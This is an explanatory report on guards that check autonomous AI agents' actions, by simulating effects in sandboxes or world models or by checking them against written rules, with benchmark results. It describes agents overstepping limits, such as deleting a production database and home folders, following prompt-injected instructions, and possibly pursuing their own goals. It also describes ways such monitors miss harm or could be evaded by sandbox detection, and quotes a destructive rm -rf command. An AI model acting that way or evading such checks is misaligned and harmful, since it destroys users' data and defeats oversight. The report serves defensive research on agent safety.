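# Simulating an Action's Effects or Checking It Against Written Rules: Two Guards on Autonomous AI Agents

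## What do the two kinds of check compare?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses and carries out steps toward a user's goal. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can also take actions. An action is a single step that changes something outside the agent, such as editing a file, running a command, sending a message or moving money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving among the settings where agents now work. In all of them, a wrong action can do irreversible harm.

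An agent can also do harm quickly. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with the backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, this took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, so a person watching the screen would have had no time to step in.

A guard is a component that receives each action the agent proposes and, before the action has any lasting effect, allows it, blocks it or hands it to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the guard in the company's own coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted. It may misjudge how much a command will affect. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads,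 or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. The guard does not need to identify which of these reasons led to a command to decide whether to allow it.

Outcome simulation judges an action by its effects. The guard either runs the action in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the real one) to see its effects or predicts them with a model. Specification conformance checks whether an action, its context and its history satisfy rules that someone wrote in advance.

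### The two checks in symbols

Write *s* for the current state of the environment: the files on a disk, the balances in a ledger, the messages that have already gone out. Write *a* for the proposed action. A simulating guard cannot look at the state that *a* would really lead to, since getting there would mean acting. What it has is a copy of the current state, *ŝ*, and some means *M* of working out the next state from that copy. It compares the result with a set *B* of bad states:

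block *a* if *M*(*ŝ*, *a*) ∈ *B*

*M* can be an ordinary operating system that runs the real command on a protected copy of the files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a guard of this type for coding agents. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command there while recording what it does, and holds back the output. A second language model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether the user's task covers them. If so, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

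*M* can also be a world model, usually a language model that predicts the state an action will lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the predictor receives the situation so far, the candidate action, the written safety constraints and the number of steps to predict ahead (the horizon). The predictor returns a verdict (risky or not), the constraints the agent is likely to break, and a reason. A gate then admits the action or sends it back for revision.

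*B* has to vary with the user's request because, as Wu and colleagues point out, deleting the same files can be exactly what one task requires and a disaster in another. The state also has to be defined broadly. A command that prints a password file changes no files, so Caper's report lists reads of credentials and attempted network connections as well as changed files.

Specification conformance evaluates a predicate, a statement that comes out true or false:

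allow *a* if *φ*(*a*, *o*, *H*) is true

Here *o* is a set of trusted facts from a source the agent cannot influence by what it says, such as a shop's own order database, and *H* is the record of what has happened so far. The idea comes from runtime verification, an older branch of computer science which, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) explains, monitors a program against a specification as it runs. A predicate can be as simple as the small Python functions in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which examine the arguments of a call and the contents of a database.

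A fuller version comes from Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, whose guard holds its policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The policy has permits (*p*), requirements (*r*) and prohibitions (*f*), and the guard allows an action exactly when

(*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(*f*₁ ∨ *f*₂ ∨ …) ∧ no rule hit an error

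The rule check allows an action only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule ran into missing or malformed data. The last condition matters because missing data can make a rule appear satisfied. For example, a rule may require that a card be absent from a list of stolen cards. If the list fails to load, a carelessly written program finds no match and lets the payment go through.

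The formula includes the history, *H*, because some harm comes from a sequence of calls rather than a single one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 483 recorded attack chains, in which individually harmless calls lead up to a harmful last step. A rule that checks only the current call has no reason to block any of the earlier ones. With the history, a policy can require the agent to read a record before changing it, or to make a given change at most once.

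### A refund and a clean-up command

Two invented cases, meant only as illustrations, show how the checks come apart.

A customer of an online shop returns an $80 jacket, and the shop's support agent proposes to refund the $80 to a gift card. The customer paid by credit card and never mentioned a gift card. The agent took the gift card's number from a note that somebody had slipped into a product page. A simulating guard runs the refund on a copy of the ledger. The shop's balance falls by $80, the gift card gains $80, and the order changes to "refunded". The set *B* contains refunds above the purchase price, double refunds and overdrawn accounts. The guard allows this refund because it is none of those.

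A conformance guard has a rule that a refund must go to the original means of payment or to another one that the customer has confirmed. The order database lists a credit card as the means of payment and the history contains no confirmation, so the guard denies the call. If the customer had confirmed this gift card, the balances afterwards would be identical. Inspecting the ledger therefore could not distinguish a legitimate refund from theft, because the difference is in what happened before the refund. Sankar and colleagues work through a similar example, in which a planted instruction leads an agent to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Their guard denies the call, the agent goes back to the customer, and the guard then allows a properly confirmed exchange.

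In the second case a coding agent has finished building a program and wants to empty the temporary folder it used. The rules permit one command for this:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

The command deletes everything inside the folder named in the variable `BUILD_DIR`. This time an earlier step failed and the variable is empty, so the command would delete everything from the top of the disk downward. Its text still exactly matches a permitted form, so a guard that checks it against a list allows it. A guard that first runs the command in a sandbox detects that it deletes 38,000 files, including the user's source code, and blocks it.

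Real software has failed in this way for years. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* describes a script in Valve's game launcher that could erase every file the user had permission to write, including those on external drives, if the variable for its data folder was empty. Agents have since made similar errors. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed a handful of reports of lost files to GPT-5.6, which had tried to redefine the variable for the user's home folder as a temporary directory and deleted the home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this happened mostly where users had switched off both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that an agent had wiped out a week of a developer's work while testing a clean-up script.

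In the invented cases, either guard could have caught what it let through with one more line. The shop could add "money on a card that the customer did not confirm" to its bad states, if the simulated state includes confirmations. The coding team could write a rule that the variable must not be empty, as O'Reilly's *Deleting Files Using an Empty Variable* recommends to people who write such scripts. But somebody has to think of each line beforehand, and each addition makes the check a little more like the other kind.

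### Misses and false alarms

A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Either rate is nearly meaningless without the other, because a guard can avoid all misses by blocking every action, or all false alarms by allowing every action.

Anthropic's tests of its guard for Claude Code show how reducing false alarms can increase misses. The company used 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own staff and 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A fast first filter, told to block when in doubt, stopped 850 of the ordinary actions (8.5%) and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. When a slower second stage reconsidered the actions the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 40 (0.4%), but misses rose to 17%. The 17% is a loose estimate because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases. A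 true rate of 10% or nearly 30% would also fit the data.

The 17% should be compared with the alternative, which for most users is clicking "approve" themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one approval request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated guard blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' low rate, since they caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were also not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files.

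In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard correctly identified the dangerous effect but misjudged whether the user had authorised it, so predicting effects more accurately would not have helped. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the guard treated the request as permission to overwrite shared history.

Both rates also measure single actions, while users care about whole tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. One study is too little evidence to rely on the exact figures, but it is a good reason not to assume that a guard's low miss rate makes an agent safe.

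### What each check depends on

Simulation depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated environment matches the real one in the respects that affect the outcome. Even a small mismatch can ruin the check. If the sandbox in the clean-up example had started with the folder variable properly filled in, the trial would have deleted a few temporary files and the guard would have approved the command that destroys the disk. Caper avoids much of this problem by running the command in the agent's own working environment and keeping the result if the approver allows it. Running the command only once also removes the risk that conditions change between check and execution, which is serious for blockchain payments. However, Caper switches off network access for the trial, because a rollback cannot recall a message that has left the machine. A single trial also shows only one run, while a formal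 proof can cover all of them.

Simulation also needs a sound judgement of what counts as bad. In Caper a language model makes that judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can misread the report or decide differently on another day. Delayed harm makes the judgement harder. Zhao and colleagues stress that an action can look safe at the current step and lead to harm only several steps later, in which case the next state contains nothing to flag.

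Conformance needs complete rules, which are hard to write. For three customer-service settings, Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules over 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. They cover only the part of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The team proved that the guard applies its rules as written, but such a proof cannot reveal missing rules.

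The rule check also needs true facts. In the same experiments, a language model stood in for the screen where a customer would confirm a change, and it sometimes produced false evidence of consent. The guard then allowed calls that satisfied every rule but that no customer had approved.

Under either kind of check, a guard can evaluate only the actions that reach it, so its placement matters. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect and eight places where designers put guards. For example, a guard that inspects tool requests at a gateway misses a network connection that agent-written code opens directly.

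Many working guards combine the two checks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, treats the world model, the safety specification and the verifier as separate parts, but argues that many useful specifications require a world model, because a rule against causing an outcome can't be applied without a way to predict what an action will cause. Zhao and colleagues' predictor takes written constraints as an input. Claude Code applies fixed permission rules first, and a language model then judges the remaining actions, under instructions to give more weight to a command's real impact than to its wording. Anthropic has since begun to give that model facts about the current state. When a command could discard unsaved work, the model now first receives a list of the changes that would be lost.

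## What does running an action in a sandbox first reveal?

Running a command in a sandbox first shows the guard what files the command changes, what connections it attempts and what it prints, while the guard can still undo all of it locally. *Tether* (2026), which describes a guard of this type, traces the idea to work from 2003 on running untrusted operations, checking their effects and committing them (making them final) only if they are safe. The term "commit" comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Caper, the guard for coding agents described above, treats every shell command as a small transaction.

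### One command from snapshot to verdict

In one test by Wu and colleagues, a coding agent proposed to run `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project. Judging by its name, the script checks dependencies, the outside packages that the project's code relies on. Caper handled the command as follows:

1. It took a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment that holds the task's files.
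2. It ran the script in that container, with networking switched off, under a tracing tool that records file operations, new processes and attempted connections.
3. It held back the output, so that nothing the script printed could reach the agent yet.
4. It reduced 165 KB of trace to a 3.4 KB effects report. The script had read `.env`, a file in which developers keep passwords and access keys, and had tried to connect to three network addresses.
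5. It gave the report to a second language model, the approver, together with the user's request, the conversation and the command. The approver judged that reading credentials and contacting outside servers went beyond a dependency check, and blocked the command.
6. It removed the container, started a fresh one from the snapshot and told the agent the reason.

The effects report has an entry for each lasting file change, attempted connection and piece of visible output. Entries for output and connections also list files that the same process had already read, so the approver can link a network attempt to the password file that the script opened first. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. Reading a credential gets an entry even if nothing further happens, but the report never contains the secret itself. The report also gives the number of events left out. The approver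 is instructed not to obey any text in this evidence, and not to treat the absence of a visible network or credential effect as proof of safety.

Telling the agent why an action was blocked lets it look for another way to do the job. In a second case, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, a command that also drops three tables. Claude Code's own guard allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran the script directly, which left the tables intact.

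### Why the command's text reveals less

The command `make clean && make` normally deletes the results of an earlier build and rebuilds the program. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. Wu and colleagues describe two projects in which an agent proposes this command. It removes a folder of build results in one project, but the source code and its recorded history in the other. A guard that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

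Shell commands can hide their content in other ways too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that surrounds a model and runs its commands, lists command names held in variables, wrappers that run whatever follows them, and code passed directly to an interpreter. Under its rule, a guard that reads text should let a command run without approval only if the guard interprets every character exactly as the shell will. This leads to more approval requests for unusual but harmless commands.

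Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called YoloFS-Ext to measure how much seeing an action's effects helps a guard. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code does no damage, so a guard that blocks the command in a twin has raised a false alarm.

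Without the effects report, Caper's approver let 18 of the 102 dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, because it treated nearly everything it could not inspect as suspicious. With the report, 8 tasks ended in harm and it blocked one twin. Wu and colleagues also had the same model predict the effects from the command and the files it refers to. Harm fell to 4 tasks, but the approver still blocked 63 twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program. Seeing what the tool did allowed the approver to clear the harmless twins.

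The report's details also matter. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm from overwritten files rose from 3 tasks to 10, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file whose size had changed. The benefit also depends on the model that approves the action. With a weaker model as approver, the report cut false alarms from 54% to 5%, but harm went from 26 tasks to 34. That increase is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the report helped the weaker model catch more harm.

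### Misses, false alarms and cost

The broader test used SABER, a benchmark of development requests that cause a specific harm, such as a leaked password or a deleted database, if the agent carries them out naively. Wu and colleagues ran its 682 shell-only tasks once with Caper, once with each of six existing systems, and once with no guard. The agent was always GLM-5.3-Flash. All figures are percentages.

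| Guard | What it judges | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | – |
| CARE | Command text, by rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command, by a model | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Request and command, by a model with a written policy | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 15.7 |
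| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Request and command, by a model with fixed categories | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | Nothing; the agent reviews its own file changes afterwards | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | User messages and tool calls, by rules and a model | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | Observed effects | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Caper | Observed effects | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

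The fairest comparison is between Caper and Claude Code's built-in guard, because both ran inside Claude Code with the same approver model. Replacing the built-in guard with Caper lowered the harm rate by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. The reduction was larger on YoloFS-Ext because it consists entirely of harm that the command's text does not show. Real commands are presumably closer to SABER's mixture, where Caper's advantage was smaller.

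Caper's low harm rate on SABER also came with fewer completed tasks. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without a guard and 48.6% with Caper. Safe refusals, including pauses to ask the user, rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Runs that ended without harm, completion or refusal rose from about 14% to about 26%. A user would probably accept this tradeoff on a production server, but perhaps not in a throwaway experiment.

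On tasks where the harm was destroyed data, Caper and Claude Code's guard both roughly halved the rate seen without a guard, but Caper did no better than Claude Code's guard (14.3% against 13.0%). This is likely because a deletion is often already visible in the command, and the hard part is deciding whether the user wanted it. Anthropic found the same weakness in the cases its own guard missed.

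YoloFS is a file system that shows an agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. On the dangerous tasks of YoloFS-Ext, the agent undid changes in 66 of 102 runs, and only 3 of those runs ended in harm. In the other 36 runs it undid nothing, and 33 ended in harm. Agents evidently do not always notice damage in a list of their own changes, which is a reason to have a separate approver judge the list before the changes become final.

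These results have several limitations. Wu and colleagues built one of the two benchmarks themselves and corrected the scoring of the other, SABER, after finding false positives. Under the original scoring, Caper's harm rate was 9.0%, still the lowest. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, for instance by writing a program that detects the sandbox and runs harmlessly inside it. The choice of agent can also matter more than the choice of guard. With no guard, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 52.7% of its SABER tasks.

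Caper adds little expense but a noticeable delay. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. At about ten approvals per task, that comes to roughly 40 seconds. Model fees were 1.9 cents per task, against 0.6 cents for the agent alone. Nearly all of the extra money goes to the approver, which costs almost as much and takes just as long when it is given no effects to read.

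### Cheaper checkpoints

The simplest way to take a snapshot is to copy everything, which takes longer as the project grows. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) copied a 250 MB project folder before each command that might change something. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds with the copy and 4.69 without it, an increase of 39%. The paper reports 14.5%, which does not match its own times.

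Yan's sandbox blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, runs read-only commands directly and takes a snapshot before running the rest. In four categories of test, with 20 attempts in each, it ran the read-only commands, blocked the listed ones, kept valid changes and restored the files after failures every time. However, it detects a failure only from the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it hit an error. A migration script that drops three tables and finishes normally reports no error, so the sandbox would keep the result. Yan's experiment is good evidence that the sandbox recovers from crashes but hardly any evidence about harm, since the system doesn't check what a successful command did.

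A more efficient method is to save only what has changed. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a typical step in their coding tasks altered about 12% of the agent's process memory and 0.005% of its files. Their sandbox, also called DeltaBox, stores files in layers. To take a checkpoint, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top for later changes. To roll back, it switches to the earlier set of layers. It checkpoints memory in a similar way, by keeping a frozen copy of the running process that shares all unchanged memory with the original. DeltaBox has to restore files and memory together, because a process whose memory refers to files that no longer exist will soon malfunction.

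A checkpoint in DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds, but this doesn't slow the agent because it runs while the agent waits for its language model. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen duplicate is no longer in memory. Two sandboxes that save whole virtual machines took about a second to save a checkpoint and about half a second to roll back. Copying the files back and repeating all the earlier commands took 14 seconds.

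Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox, which has no approver, for agents that explore several approaches and undo the bad ones. In a guard like Caper, near-instant rollback would save about a second per blocked command, but the approver would still take three seconds. Fast checkpoints would help more if a guard had to undo a long series of steps or tried several candidate actions before choosing one.

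### Several steps as one transaction

Some harm is visible only when an agent's steps are considered together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Reading the logs is necessary and notifying the team is expected, but the message may contain something derived from the key.

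The Cordon system combines a trial run with a check against declared rules by treating the whole task as one transaction. File changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent can see, and outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each file or message derives from, so it can follow a key from a log through a summary to a message, even if the summary doesn't quote the key exactly. At the end, it checks the whole task against its rules and either makes the file changes final and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both.

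Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a violation, such as a routine-looking helper command that writes to a sensitive configuration file. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything became final. Stand-ins for existing kinds of defence stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. The perfect score deserves some caution because the same team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, and the rival defences were simplified versions rather than finished products. The team also didn't test harmless versions of the workflows, so the experiment didn't measure a false-alarm rate. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, 100% in both cases on the other), which suggests that it doesn't interfere much with ordinary tasks.

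The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and in all 15 trials the agent could resume its work correctly afterwards. Developers often use Git, which tracks versions of files, for the same purpose. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences and failed the resumption check every time, because it ignores files that Git does not track. With a clean-up command added, the agent could resume correctly in 12 of 15 trials. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a user approved every flagged step. When Cordon rejected risky steps instead, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. Like Yan's sandbox, Cordon copies the working folder before it runs a command, so large projects would slow it down, a problem DeltaBox avoids.

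### Effects that leave the sandbox

A local rollback cannot reverse an email, a payment or a write to a remote database, because the change is on another machine. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever undoes the action must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it from the server.

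Irreversible actions are common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call and labeled 115 of them irreversible, which is 57% of the tools that do more than read. The labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 67 moved to a higher class and 6 to a lower one, so the true share could well be larger.

Caper switches off the network during the trial, which makes the trial less like a real run. A script that downloads a file and then processes it will stop at the failed download, so the trial does not reveal what the processing would have done. Caper's designers suggest allowing access to trusted sources such as package registries, since anything downloaded stays inside the container and is removed by a rollback. If an action sends a request to change a remote system, the trial shows the attempt and its destination but not the result.

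A sandbox run can also miss delayed effects, because tracing ends when the command does. *Tether* pauses any background process that outlives its command until the guard decides, but it does not trace what the process does later, so a policy may have to forbid such processes. Some delayed effects leave an early sign. For example, a command that schedules a nightly job changes a file, and Caper's approver is instructed to look for such preparations. On SABER's persistence tasks, Caper reduced harm from 20.4% to 7.4%, but with the version inside Claude Code, harm was still 18.5%. The approver may find no sign of a program that waits for a certain date, or of harm spread over several innocent-looking commands.

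Researchers have proposed two main ways to handle outside effects. The first is to hold an outgoing action until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them. It queues the email, tells the agent that the email is waiting, and sends it only when all the bookings are final.

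The second reply is a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one, such as a refund or a cancellation. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Compensation can be incomplete, since a hotel may keep a fee after a cancellation, and some actions have no compensating action.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the difference with 500 emails that should not have been sent, because a booking had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan. Compensation alone let 400 through. A method that returns to a checkpoint and repeats the work let 200 through, partly because a repeated step can send its message again. When the system held emails until commit, it sent none of the 500, and all 500 legitimate emails still arrived. This result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately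 labelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 were sent.

Holding an action also means the agent must continue without the real reply. That is fine for a confirmation email but not for a database query whose answer determines the next step. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool for trying out shell scripts, suggests that the user type in the reply they expect, but the result is only as accurate as the user's guess. The action itself remains untested, so the guard can check a message's recipient and wording but not what happens after delivery.

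Neither reply can make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If an agent must pay two suppliers and the second payment fails, the first has already gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the remote services can solve this, by offering a protocol in which each service first reserves the change and then confirms or cancels it on request. Mail servers and most web services don't offer such a protocol. Little research on agents addresses recovery either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

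The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how much an action's effects can depend on the remote service. According to the cloud provider Railway, whose account Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a deletion request. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a request sent by a program took effect immediately. A sandbox without network access would have shown only a failed connection to Railway's address. The command's text was more informative than its local effects because it contained the word `volumeDelete`.

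Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), although OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, which gives customers time to reverse a deletion that no sandbox on their own machines could have undone.

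## Can a model predict the effects instead?

A guard can try out an action only if it has a copy of whatever the action would change. PocketOS could not copy Railway's servers to test a deletion, and a guard cannot copy a bank's ledger, another company's website or a real kitchen. In these cases it can use a world model to predict the effects. A world model can also predict effects that occur after the command ends, which a trial run does not show.

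The drawback is that the guard then relies on a prediction that may be wrong. For example, a language model that read PocketOS's deletion request could have wrongly predicted that the customer would have 48 hours to reverse the deletion, as with deletions made on Railway's website.

### How a world-model guard works

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent trying to get a Python project running proposes to change the system-wide version of Python. This fixes the immediate problem, so a guard that looks only at the current step would probably allow it. But other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them can mean reinstalling the system.

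SafePred handles each action in four steps:

1. A language model, which serves as the world model, receives the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies.
2. It predicts the immediate change on the screen. It also predicts the long-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task or creates an obstacle that nobody can undo.
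3. It lists the policies that these effects would break, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a set limit, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes a new action, which goes through the same check.

SafePred describes an action's long-term effect in a sentence or two instead of predicting every step. One reason is that errors add up. A predictor that got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get six steps in a row right only 53% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a system which searches for actions with good predicted outcomes can favour actions whose outcomes the model overrates. A guard that lets an agent revise an action until the predictor accepts it could have the same problem.

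Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o, using Qwen3-Max as the world model. On WASP, a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in web pages, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies from 54.8% to 97.6%, and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, which covers planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes in desktop programs, compliance rose from 87% to 99% and success from 22% to 35%. HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current step, reached about 93% compliance on both benchmarks but had lower success rates than SafePred, at 76.2% on WASP and 24% on OS-Harm.

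Little of this gain seems to come from foreseeing delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. They list 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code that causes trouble later. The agent complied in 41 of these without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, it also complied in all 44 but completed only one. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on the long-term tasks as 35%, but that is the figure for the whole benchmark. Its other results imply 11 successes with SafePred and 10 without a guard. When the team removed the long-term prediction, the agent complied in 41 tasks again, so only three tasks provide evidence that looking further ahead helped.

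SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and tripled the time per task.

### Prediction without words

Much of that delay comes from having a large language model write out its forecasts. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 7 to 19 seconds for each SafePred check. Their own guard, also called DreamGuard, takes about 25 milliseconds because it predicts in numbers rather than text.

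A small language model first converts the task, the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run so far and predicts what the summary will be after the action. It uses this prediction to estimate the risk that the action is itself harmful and the risk that the run is heading toward harm. To train the second estimate, Lin and colleagues used runs in which the first harmful step was known. The step just before it received a target of 1, the one before that 0.51, and the one before that 0.26. The guard combines both estimates with those from recent steps and stops the run if the result exceeds a threshold the team set using harmless runs.

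DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. It intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of harmful runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of harmless runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 27 harmful and 27 harmless runs, and the guard had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, it caught 74% to 77% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of harmless ones. Prediction did help on one of these three, where false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4% when the network scored the current state instead of the predicted next one.

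In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, Lin and colleagues used 48 harmful and 52 harmless tasks:

| Guard | Harmful tasks handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

TS-Guard came within three tasks of DreamGuard without predicting future states. SafePred did much worse than in its own paper. The benchmark was different, and a guard often performs worse when a rival team sets it up, but the gap is still a reason not to expect SafePred's original results in other settings.

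*SeerGuard* (2026) presents a guard that predicts the next screen for agents that operate phones. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places a guard on the server that supplies an agent's tools. This guard predicts the result of a tool call and can then block the call or remove tools that would be dangerous in the next state. For example, if an agent has gained administrator access, the guard might remove the tool for switching off the firewall, so the agent would have to open a single port instead.

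On ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tool use, SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usefulness fell further, from 0.54 to 0.42. The training data included tools from ToolEmu, so these results do not show how well the guard would predict the effects of unfamiliar tools.

### Advice compared with enforcement

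In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a study that used two environments to examine how much predictions themselves contribute to safety. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with limits on which tools and records an agent may use and where information may go. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

The team compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without a predictor. In the second, which they call "prediction-informed", the agent could consult a predictor but could also ignore it. In the third, "prediction-constrained", a guard checked every eligible action, sent rejected ones back for revision and checked the revisions too. The same language model normally served as both agent and predictor.

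The digital scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when an agent exceeds its limits. The household figures are percentages of tasks.

| Agent model | Prediction | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| | Advisory | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
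| | Enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| | Advisory | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 20.0 |
| | Enforced | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| | Advisory | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 28.9 |
| | Enforced | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| | Advisory | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
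| | Enforced | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

Enforcement improved digital safety for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell noticeably for GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra, but little or not at all for Qwen and Gemini. Only Gemini completed more household tasks safely under enforcement.

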